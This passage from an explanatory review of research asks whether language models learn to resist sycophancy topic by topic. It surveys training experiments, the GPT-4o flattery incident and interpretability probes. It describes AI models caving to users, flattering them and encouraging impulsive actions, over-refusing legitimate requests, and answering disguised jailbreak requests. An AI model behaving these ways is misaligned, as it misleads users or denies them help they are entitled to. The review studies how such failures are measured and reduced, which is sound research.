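Anthropic used these findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers identified the ways users pushed back that tended to make Claude sycophantic, such as criticising its first assessment or giving it a lot of one-sided detail. They then built synthetic conversations about relationships around these patterns. For each conversation, Claude wrote two replies, and another instance of Claude graded how well each reply followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave.

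The researchers then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave a new model part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, then graded what it wrote next. This makes the test harder because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said.

Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved across guidance domains. If the relationship training caused the wider improvement, that would be evidence that models don't learn to be frank purely topic by topic.

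Anthropic does not claim that the relationship training caused the drop in sycophancy, because many things change between model generations. It had no version of Opus 4.7 that differed only in lacking that training, so it could not tell how much the training contributed. Other new training data could have reduced sycophancy in every domain.

The researchers' choice of test conversations may also have exaggerated the improvement. They picked conversations in which earlier models had failed, and a model that fails once may do better on a second attempt even without more training. If some of the failures came from Opus 4.6, the test would be slightly unfair to it. Claude also graded both the training and the results, so the new models may have partly learned to produce what a Claude grader scores highly.

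Even if the training caused the improvement, the model may not have become more honest in general. The scenarios were all about relationships, although the grading followed a document that covers Claude's conduct as a whole. The model might have learned to say what its knowledge supports, or it might only have learned to resist users who sound emotional or give one-sided accounts. Resisting such users would also help in conversations about other subjects. Distinguishing the two explanations would again require testing the model with users whose objections were right.

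A model that becomes less agreeable can develop other problems. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report on tests and risks published with the model in June 2026, describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. It also notes a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A score for sycophancy alone would not have shown this increase.

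### General rules and topic-specific work

Developers' main honesty rules don't refer to particular subjects. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists headings from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, including "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic". Techyes says the rules require ChatGPT to give the same factual answer however the user phrases the question, and to politely correct users' false statements. Anthropic says Claude's constitution likewise asks for honest guidance that respects the user's autonomy. Neither standard makes an exception for subjects where mistakes are harmless.

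But the Model Spec also has rules for particular subjects, including regulated advice, mental health discussions and self-harm. A model trained to follow the whole document could therefore learn both general honesty and special habits for sensitive topics.

A rule also does little unless training and testing enforce it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that this behaviour may not always reflect the document's ideals. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, even though the company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update reached users.

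The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its tests before release included questions about suicide and health, and poor results on safety tests could block a launch, but none of its release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the automated tests looked good and trial users liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

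A model could therefore pass its tests on high-stakes subjects while becoming more sycophantic in general. We would expect this if a developer protects some subjects and leaves others to a general reward that can weaken. However, OpenAI did not publish sycophancy rates by subject, so its account doesn't show that GPT-4o stayed firm on health.

User ratings could also create differences between subjects without any safety tuning. In another study of real conversations, Anthropic looked at exchanges that could undermine people's control over their own lives, which mostly involved personal and emotionally charged decisions. Users tended to view these exchanges favourably at the time, but those who seemed to have acted on them often rated them poorly. Ratings collected during a conversation might therefore reward agreement more on personal subjects than on geography. OpenAI's account does not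 compare ratings by subject, so this is a guess.

OpenAI's first remedies were general. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and add more safeguards for honesty. It later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

OpenAI's next major project, described in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), addressed three areas separately: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. For each area, the company mapped the possible harms, wrote a detailed guide to good and bad replies, checked it with clinicians, trained the model and measured the results. The table shows how often GPT-5 followed the guides on difficult test conversations before and after the update.

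| Area | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related beliefs | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The earlier model did best on self-harm and suicide, the only one of the three areas that OpenAI already included in its standard safety tests. This suggests that what it had learned about suicide did not fully carry over to delusions, even though both involve people in distress. But the three sets of conversations may differ in difficulty, and OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose. Independent clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of their ratings, so good replies are hard to define in these areas.

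OpenAI's work on delusions comes closest to a factual dispute. In one of its examples, a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and ChatGPT replies that no aircraft or outside force can do that. The company also clarified in its Model Spec that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental or emotional distress. A general commitment to honesty would already require this, as well as the same firmness towards a calm user who is wrong about history. Training on the narrower rule might make models firm only about beliefs that seem related to distress.

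Later records are also mostly organised by topic. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports safeguard tests on user wellbeing, child safety, bias and election integrity. OpenAI's later work on recognising risks that build up over a conversation covers only self-harm and harm to others, though the company may extend it to areas such as biology.

OpenAI, however, has begun to collect difficult prompts for every principle in the Model Spec, including those on honesty. *SpecEval* (2025) does something similar from outside the companies. One model writes test prompts for each statement in a developer's published rules, the model under test answers them, and a judge model decides whether the answers comply. In the main comparisons, the model under test is also the judge, so the results show whether it follows its developer's rules by its own judgement. Such a test could show whether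 a model follows an honesty rule more closely in medicine than in history if it included prompts on both and reported the results separately.

Developers also handle some sensitive subjects outside the model's training. When Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai. OpenAI went further, announcing in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system may switch models for a single message and then switch back (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

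A person who finds ChatGPT firmer about self-harm than about history may therefore be comparing two different models. The assistant would then be firmer on some subjects than on others, even if each model inside it were equally firm on all of them.

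## Training in one domain and testing in another

Anthropic's relationship training suggested that frankness learned on one subject might spread to others, but only a controlled experiment can show whether it does. In such an experiment, researchers train one copy of a model to hold firm on one subject, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on a subject the training did not cover. Any reliable difference between the copies must come from the training.

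Training a model to hold firm in one domain and testing it in another is the most direct test of whether models learn firmness topic by topic. If they do, the trained and untrained copies should cave equally often in the new domain. But a trained copy that caves less often may only be stubborn, as Llama-3.1-8B was after being trained only to resist in DuET-PD, so the experiment also has to measure how often it accepts warranted corrections in the new domain.

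### Letters about drugs with two names

In *When helpfulness backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked five models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic one instead. Both names referred to the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen do, so switching would achieve nothing. The models had the knowledge to notice this, because they had matched the names almost perfectly in earlier tests.

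The researchers chose 50 drugs, from very common names to rarer ones. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B refused the most requests, but only 21.

The model goes along with a claim that it has the knowledge to reject. This is not caving in the strict sense, because the model has no earlier answer to give up and the user does not argue. Safety tuning may not have applied, since a reader who followed the letter would keep taking the same drug.

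Better prompts led to many more refusals. When told they could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 requests and GPT-4 refused 32, while the Llama models barely changed. When also told to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each refused 47 requests and gave the right reason. Llama3-70B refused 46 and GPT-4o-mini 31. Llama3-8B refused 33, up from one, but did not explain what was wrong. So most of the models could use what they knew but did not do so unprompted. Chen and colleagues point out that such hints are not a general solution, because whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance which fact matters.

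Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples. Each example paired one of the original requests with a refusal that a GPT model had written with the help of both hints. They tested the fine-tuned models on four new sets of name pairs, covering cancer drugs, performers, writers and places. The two names in each pair again referred to the same thing, as Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens do. The table gives the results for 100 requests about cancer drugs, with no hints in the prompt.

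| Model | Refused before training | Refused after training | Refused with the right reason, before | Refused with the right reason, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 100 | 5 | 79 |
| Llama3-8B | 30 | 99 | 0 | 70 |

Chen and colleagues describe the results for performers, writers and places as similar, although in the text they give exact counts only for cancer drugs. The models therefore also applied what they had learned from drug examples to subjects outside medicine.

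To check for over-rejection, the researchers wrote 20 requests that a model should fulfil: ten based on real drug recalls, five on hypothetical event cancellations and five on real government announcements. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and Llama3-8B fulfilled 12. When the models refused, they explained that the request might be unrealistic. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed.

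Refusing a quarter or more of sensible requests is a considerable drawback, though Chen and colleagues see the result as a successful balance. The sample is also small, so GPT-4o-mini's 5 refusals out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 49%. The benchmark scores are weak evidence against excessive refusal, because a model can answer exam questions as well as before and still refuse to write a legitimate warning.

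### Honesty, or a habit of rejecting one kind of request

The new sets changed the subject but kept the form of the request. Every letter warned people against something under one name and recommended the same thing under another. A model could score 100% by refusing every letter of this form, without checking whether both names referred to the same thing.

GPT-4o-mini probably did more than that. It gave the right reason for 79 of the 100 cancer drugs, so it was using knowledge about drugs that did not appear in the training examples. But it refused the other 21 without giving the right reason, and Llama3-8B did so 29 times. These refusals, together with the refusals of valid requests, suggest that the models learned both to check the names and to be more suspicious of such letters in general. A larger set of letters about pairs of different drugs, some with true warnings and some with false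 ones, would show how much each contributed.

The training examples also contained only requests that the models should refuse, so they did not teach the models where refusal should end. Commercial safety tuning is done alongside many ordinary examples in which the assistant helps. A habit of refusing dangerous medical requests may therefore stay within medicine, even though the habit in this experiment spread easily. The experiment shows that refusal can spread from one subject to another, but not that safety tuning has caused this.

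### Training a model to ignore the user's suggestion

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used a method that does not require anyone to write better answers. A model often answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion, so its own answer can serve as the training target. The simpler of their two methods has three steps:

1. The model answers a plain multiple-choice question, and the researchers save the answer.
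2. They add a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. They train the model to give the saved answer to the altered question.

The second method works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. It trains the model so that these numbers are nearly the same with and without the user's opinion. For each word fragment *t* that ends both prompts and each layer *l* of the network, the training penalty is

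‖*h*(*t*, *l*, with opinion) − *h*₀(*t*, *l*, without opinion)‖²

where *h* is the activation in the model under training and *h*₀ is the activation in the original model. The total penalty is the average over all fragments and layers.

The training questions came from ARC and OpenBookQA, which cover school science, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The test used MMLU, whose 57 subjects include law, medicine and history. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested. The last column gives accuracy on the same exam without a suggestion, before and after training on saved answers.

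| Model | Original | Trained on saved answers | Trained on activations | Trained with DPO | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.0%, then 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 76.9%, then 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 65.9%, then 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 81.4%, then 82.3% |
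| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 90.3%, then 89.1% |

Both forms of consistency training improved all five models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash, the firmest at the start, gained little. DPO trained the models to prefer the saved answer over the one they gave under the user's influence. It worked best of all on the smallest model but made Gemini 13 points worse. Depending on the method and the model, training against sycophancy can therefore fail to carry over to a new exam, or even make a model do worse on it.

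The gains suggest that resistance learned mostly on science and reasoning questions carries over to other subjects, but the published scores combine all 57 subjects, so the improvement could be large in physics and absent in law or medicine. The user also applied the same kind of pressure in training and testing, naming a preferred option in a multiple-choice question.

Consistency training clearly risks making models reject warranted corrections. As in resist-only training, the user was always wrong, so a model could do well by ignoring users altogether. The target is also the model's own answer, so the model is trained to keep that answer even when it is wrong. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, but they did not measure what happened when the user suggested the right answer.

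### Separate training for harmful requests

Irpan and colleagues applied the same methods to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a harmful request. For each model, they collected between 830 and 1,330 cases in which it refused the plain request but answered a disguised version, then trained it to refuse both. On one test set, the share of disguised requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also answered fewer harmless requests that only looked dangerous, down from 98.1% to 73.1% on one set.

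These results don't show whether training against sycophancy changes how a model handles harmful requests. The researchers trained separate copies for the two problems, and they don't report testing the sycophancy-trained copies on harmful requests or the jailbreak-trained copies on suggested wrong answers. The second test would help assess the safety explanation. If a copy trained only to refuse disguised harmful requests also kept more of its right answers about history, safety tuning could be a source of general firmness. If it didn't, the case for topic-specific refusal would be stronger.

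### Changing the kind of pressure

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested transfer between kinds of pressure. Their method, SMART, trains a model to reason before it gives in or holds firm. It first searches through many possible lines of reasoning, exploring more of them where the model is unsure. It then rewards each step for how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer:

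reward for a step = *H*(before the step) − *H*(after the step)

Here *H* is the entropy of the distribution over answers. The model also earns a reward if its final answer is right.

Beigi and colleagues distinguish between a user who objects after the model has answered and a user who puts a wrong claim into the question. When users objected, the original LLaMA2-7B was right on only 12.4% of questions, compared with 55.6% without pressure. Training on objections raised this to 51.6%, while training only on wrong claims raised it to 31.6%, about half as much of an improvement. Training on objections also raised accuracy on questions containing wrong claims, from 6.8% to 35.2%.

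Even a small change of wording lowered accuracy. The model trained on "I don't think that's right, are you sure" answered 38.9% of questions correctly when the user instead wrote "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", 12.7 points lower than with the familiar wording. When training used one of two datasets of wrong claims and testing used the other, accuracy was 24.5% in one direction and 37.8% in the other.

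In the drug experiment, almost all of the effect remained when the subject changed but the form of the request stayed the same. In SMART, only part of the effect remained when the form of pressure changed, although the questions still covered a mixture of subjects. This suggests that what a model learns may depend more on what the user does than on what the conversation is about. The comparison is rough, because the models, training methods and measures all differ. If the pattern holds, training a model only on users who ask for dangerous drugs might leave it vulnerable to users who argue about the same drugs.

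SMART was better than simpler training at keeping the model willing to accept correct suggestions. Beigi and colleagues collected 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. LLaMA2 accepted 72.1% of these suggestions after SMART training, close to the 75.2% it accepted when only prompted to think step by step. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples of disagreeing with users, it accepted 35.2%. Firmness and openness to correction can therefore improve together, or at least one can improve without reducing the other. But the researchers did not repeat this check in the transfer tests or report results by subject.

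A later method trains models without using correct answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a small model answer each question 64 times while a user pressed an opinion. With each answer, the model also predicted how people would answer. The reward favoured accurate predictions and answers that were more common among the 64 than the predictions implied. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

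This method comes closer than the others to training general honesty, since the reward is meant to bring out what the model itself believes. But the training and test questions came from the same mixture of subjects, including health, science, mathematics and capital cities. Leaving the health questions out of training and then testing on them would show whether the effect transfers to a new subject.

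### Making a model warmer

If firmness depends partly on a general disposition, training unrelated to any particular subject should be able to weaken it in every domain. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide a test in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer, more caring style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

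The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions, even when the user expressed no opinion.

| Test | Subject | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 4.9 points |

Accuracy fell more in medicine than in trivia, the opposite of what we would expect if safety tuning protected medical answers. But this doesn't show that warmth had a stronger effect on medicine, because the same increase in the odds of an error can raise the error rate by more percentage points in a subject where the model already makes many mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that warmth training multiplied those odds by about 1.5 on average, which would raise an error rate of 5% to about 7.5%, but a rate of 35%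 to about 45%.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a wrong belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Across the four sets, the warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the original models', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. These figures combine all the subjects, and the researchers show the separate results only in charts. The error rates in the table are therefore the best published figures on whether the effect is similar across subjects, but they measure accuracy without pressure, and firmness could vary across subjects in a different way. The user's beliefs were always wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether warm models became more open to good corrections.

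The style itself seems to have caused the decline. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. So training data that isn't about any particular subject can make a model less accurate and more sycophantic in several subjects at once. This is hard to explain if models learn all their firmness topic by topic. The training may have changed the model's honesty, or only how much weight it gives to pleasing the user.

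The warm models still refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the originals did. They may have kept refusing because their training data included many examples of warm refusals. According to the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the researchers drew equally from six types of conversation, one of which consisted of refusals. This explanation is simpler than supposing that refusals held up because they and correct medical answers came from different safety tuning.

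Later work also suggests that refusals are less secure than this check implies. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Both findings can be true, since a model may keep refusing obvious requests while becoming more likely to comply with disguised ones.

### The stage at which caving appears

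All these experiments start with models that developers have already trained as assistants. Yao and colleagues traced caving in conversation to post-training and found that it appears as early as supervised fine-tuning, before anyone has rewarded the model for pleasing a rater.

In the Tülu-3 family, the model caved most after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced caving. In the OLMo-2 family, caving increased at each training stage. Preference training is therefore unlikely to be the sole cause. But Yao and colleagues cite Blank and colleagues, who place most of the increase at the preference stage, so each stage's effect probably depends on the developer's data and methods.

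A model also seems able to behave well in one way but not in others. Yao and colleagues looked for models that kept a confident answer when the user merely objected, trusted credible sources more than discredited ones, and changed uncertain answers more readily than certain ones. Each behaviour appeared in some models, but no model showed all three. Qwen2.5 came close to showing the third. When a user suggested a wrong alternative after it had answered, it gave up nearly all its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones.

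Yao and colleagues' data could show whether post-training makes models cave more in some subjects than in others, but their published results do not, because they combine the 20 questions sampled from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Twenty questions are too few to compare individual subjects, but combining six medical subjects would give 120, enough to detect a large difference from law or mathematics. Repeating this comparison at every training stage would show whether any gap between domains already exists in the base model or appears during post-training.

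### Results of the transfer experiments

The table lists the experiments in which training and testing differed in subject or in kind of pressure. Most did not measure flip rates directly, so the table gives the nearest available figure. The last column is blank because no figures were reported for how often the model accepted a correction on the new material. The results are evidence that resistance can spread, but without those figures we can't tell whether the model became more honest or just more stubborn.

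| Experiment | Trained on | Tested on | Change in wrongful flips, or nearest measure | Change in accepted corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Drugs with two names | Cancer drugs with two names | False requests fulfilled: 88% to 0% | |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama3-8B | Drugs with two names | Cancer drugs with two names | False requests fulfilled: 70% to 1% | |
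| Chen and colleagues, both models | Drugs with two names | Performers, writers and places with two names | Similar decreases | |
| Irpan and colleagues, five models trained on saved answers | School science and reasoning | 57 exam subjects, pooled | User's wrong answer chosen less often, by 3.2 to 12.8 points | |
| Beigi and colleagues, LLaMA2 | Wrong claims in the question, mixed subjects | Objections after the answer, mixed subjects | Accuracy under pressure: 12.4% to 31.6% | |
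| Beigi and colleagues, LLaMA2 | Objections after the answer, mixed subjects | Wrong claims in the question, mixed subjects | Accuracy under pressure: 6.8% to 35.2% | |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, five models | General conversations in a warm style | Medicine, misconceptions, disinformation and trivia, pooled | Errors when the user stated a false belief: 11 points higher than in the original models | |

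## Evidence from inside the models: one sense of truth or several

The training experiments measured only what models wrote, but an honest model and a stubborn one can write the same reply. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the activations behind the reply. They can look for a signal that tracks truth, check whether the same signal appears across subjects, and test whether the model uses it.

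### Reading and changing a model's activations

To train a probe for truth, researchers run many true and false statements through a model, record its activations and look for a direction that separates the two groups. One simple method subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 numbers at each layer, but two are enough to show how this works. The following example uses invented averages.

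| Subject | True statements | False statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (2, 6) |
| Medicine | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (2, −6) |

The geography probe scores an activation (*x*, *y*) as 2*x* + 6*y*. A typical true statement about geography scores 20 and a typical false one −20, so the probe can tell them apart. In medicine, true statements score −16 and false ones 16, so the probe gets them backwards. Yet *x* alone separates true from false in both subjects. A probe trained on both would learn to use *x*, because the differences in *y* cancel out.

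A model may therefore have a shared signal for truth even if a probe fails to transfer. Successful transfer shows that some pattern correlates with truth in both sets of statements, but the pattern could be something else, such as odd wording in the false statements, and the model may not use it when choosing a reply.

Steering tests whether the model uses the direction by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running and checking whether the output changes. Adding (2, 6) to the activations for the typical false statement about geography gives (1, 3), the values for the typical true one. If later layers rely on these numbers, the model should treat the false statement as true.

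The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Five kinds of truth, and sycophancy

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction (such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor) and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the other four.

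The researchers also built a set of sycophantic answers. They asked the model science, mathematics and medical questions from MMLU without pressure and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, with a user who claimed expert credentials and preferred one option. If that option differed from the model's first answer and the model switched to it, the researchers counted the new answer as sycophantic lying. In the honest comparison, the same user preferred the model's own answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting agreement.

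Probes trained on sycophancy and tested on the five kinds of truth, or the reverse, scored only about 0.55. But a probe trained on all six together did well on each of them, so a shared direction exists, as in the invented example.

Post-training seems to make models represent sycophancy less like the other kinds. Probes trained on four of the kinds scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. This fits the evidence that caving in conversation comes from post-training. Two Qwen models showed the same shift only when the researchers penalised large weights in the probe more heavily, so the result depends partly on the probe's design.

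Steering the model along the shared direction also worked poorly. On 1,024 factual questions, steering Llama-3.1-8B along directions specific to one domain improved the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along the shared direction reduced them by about 7%. Both effects are small, but they suggest that a model can contain a general signal for truth without relying on it to answer, and a model would have to rely on it to be honest across domains.

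Other work seems to find several unrelated senses of truth. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for correct answers from a science exam, a biology exam and a test of common misconceptions in five models with at most 8 billion parameters. Most of the cosines between these directions were between −0.17 and 0.17, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

A low cosine is weaker evidence of separate truth signals than it appears. It treats thousands of dimensions equally, although activations may vary along fewer than a hundred of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a version that gives more weight to the directions in which activations vary:

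cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This version explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Some pairs of probes transferred almost perfectly even though their ordinary cosine was close to zero.

How well a truth probe transfers between tasks also depends on the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task transferred weakly to factual recall when the prompt contained no instructions. The same kind of probe scored 0.96 on factual recall when the prompt included an instruction to assess truth.

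### Attention heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for shared attention heads instead of shared directions. Attention heads are model components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In the sycophancy task, a user stated a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct. In the task Pandey calls factual lying, the model judged whether an isolated statement was true.

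For each task, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between right and wrong answers. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same for both tasks, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the tasks shared 40% to 87% of their top heads. In the control experiments, tasks about sentiment or topic shared far fewer.

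Pandey then switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model's rate of agreement with incorrect users rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore helped the model resist users, but it must have had other ways to judge isolated statements.

The effect differed in other models. Qwen3-8B originally agreed with every user who was wrong, and switching off its shared heads lowered that rate by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on isolated statements stayed at 50%, but this tells us little because guessing would also score 50%. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, perhaps because other parts of the model could do the same work. The evidence that the two tasks share heads is therefore stronger than the evidence about what those heads do.

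Post-training can change behaviour a great deal while leaving most of the overlap in place. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and its sycophancy rate is 3.5% rather than 39%. Yet the two tasks share 51 of the top 72 heads in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 57 in Llama-3.1-70B. Pandey also used DPO to reduce sycophancy in two small models, from 28% to 2% and from 52% to 28%, but transfer between the sycophancy and lying probes changed by less than 0.03.

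Models may handle opinions differently from facts. When users stated opinions on contested matters, many of the same heads were active, but their outputs pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the one for factual errors. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that this separation varies between models. Probes trained on either factual or opinion sycophancy and tested on the other lost 0.06 to 0.07 in AUROC in Gemma-3-12B, but 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. In models like Llama-3.1-8B, firmness on facts may therefore be a poor predictor of firmness on opinions.

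### Why the two results differ

Pandey's sycophancy probes transferred much better than those in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, but the two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the main transfer test | Llama-3.3-70B | Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Questions | Science, mathematics and medicine | Trivia |
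| User | Claims expertise and states an answer | States an answer |
| Activations read | While the model answers | Just before the model replies |
| What the sycophancy probe separates | Answers that abandon the model's earlier answer from answers that keep it | Users who are wrong from users who are right |
| Transfer score (AUROC) | About 0.55 | 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, 0.61 in the smallest |

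The results are compatible because the probes detect different things. Pandey's probe detects whether the user has made a mistake, and it works much like a probe for false statements. The other probe detects whether the model is giving an answer it did not give before. A model could detect the user's mistake and then repeat it with activations that differ from those for an ordinary false statement.

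Pandey also suggests that the gap arises because full probes pick up details of one task, while a simple difference between averages captures what the tasks share. But this is probably not the reason, because the paper's appendix describes the transferring probe as a standard logistic regression on the full activations.

The probe scores also don't quite support the claim in Pandey's title. The probe's training data include every case where the user was wrong, whether or not the model agreed, so the signal might be weaker when the model caves than when it disagrees. In Tang and colleagues' 25-turn arguments, though, models that caved often kept the correct fact in their reasoning.

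If models that cave do detect the error, ignorance can't be the only reason they cave more in some domains than in others. A model might detect errors equally well in medicine and history but hold firm more often in medicine. Neither experiment can show this, because one pools medicine with physics and mathematics and the other uses general trivia.

### Less sycophancy without more refusal

If a model refuses dangerous requests for the same reason it resists mistaken users, making it less sycophantic should also make it refuse more. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this in three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

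They first had each model write a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 requests. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, to find the feature that differed most between the two kinds of answers. In the smallest model, adding this feature made 87.7% of initially independent replies sycophantic, and subtracting it made 57.4% of initially sycophantic replies objective.

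The main experiment used the feature during training. Wang and colleagues trained the models on a mixture of sycophantic and ordinary replies while adding the sycophancy feature to their activations, then removed the feature before testing. Adding it reduced the sycophancy that the models learned. The feature already did part of the work of producing a sycophantic reply, so the weights had less to learn. In the researchers' simplified account, adding an amount β leaves a lasting change of

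−β*w* / (*w* + ρ)

where *w* is the pull of the training examples and ρ is the model's resistance to change. If the two are equal, half of the added push returns as a lasting push in the opposite direction.

Training with the added feature reduced sycophancy by 43.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 53.5 in the largest, compared with the same training without it. But refusal of 296 clearly harmful requests fell by 7.1 points in the smallest model and rose by only 1.7 in the largest. In the middle model, sycophancy fell substantially and refusal fell slightly. Random features sometimes increased refusal at least as much as the sycophancy feature did, so the small gain in the largest model may have had nothing to do with sycophancy.

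This supports the idea that models refuse plainly harmful requests through a partly separate mechanism. The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues also support it, since they became more sycophantic but kept refusing such requests.

The separation was less clear when users applied pressure. Wang and colleagues added a sentence or two of praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to the same harmful requests and urged the model to comply. Training on sycophantic replies made the models refuse these requests less often, and adding the feature during training prevented much of that decline. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

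| Model | Refusal lost after ordinary sycophantic training | Refusal regained by adding the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 27.7 | 26.4 |

So a model's general tendency to please users affected its firmness even on dangerous subjects. If safety tuning had created a completely separate mechanism, training on sycophantic replies should have done less damage. Most plausibly, the model has one mechanism for recognising a harmful request, but whether it keeps refusing depends partly on how much weight it gives to pleasing the user.

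There are three reasons to be careful with this reading. The 1,400 requests used to find the feature included harmful ones, so the feature may partly represent compliance with such requests. The researchers also used stronger settings for the pressure test and describe some of these choices as exploratory. Finally, the test did not include any factual disputes, so a model that keeps refusing under pressure might still abandon a correct medical fact.

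### Sceptical users on climate, vaccines and evolution

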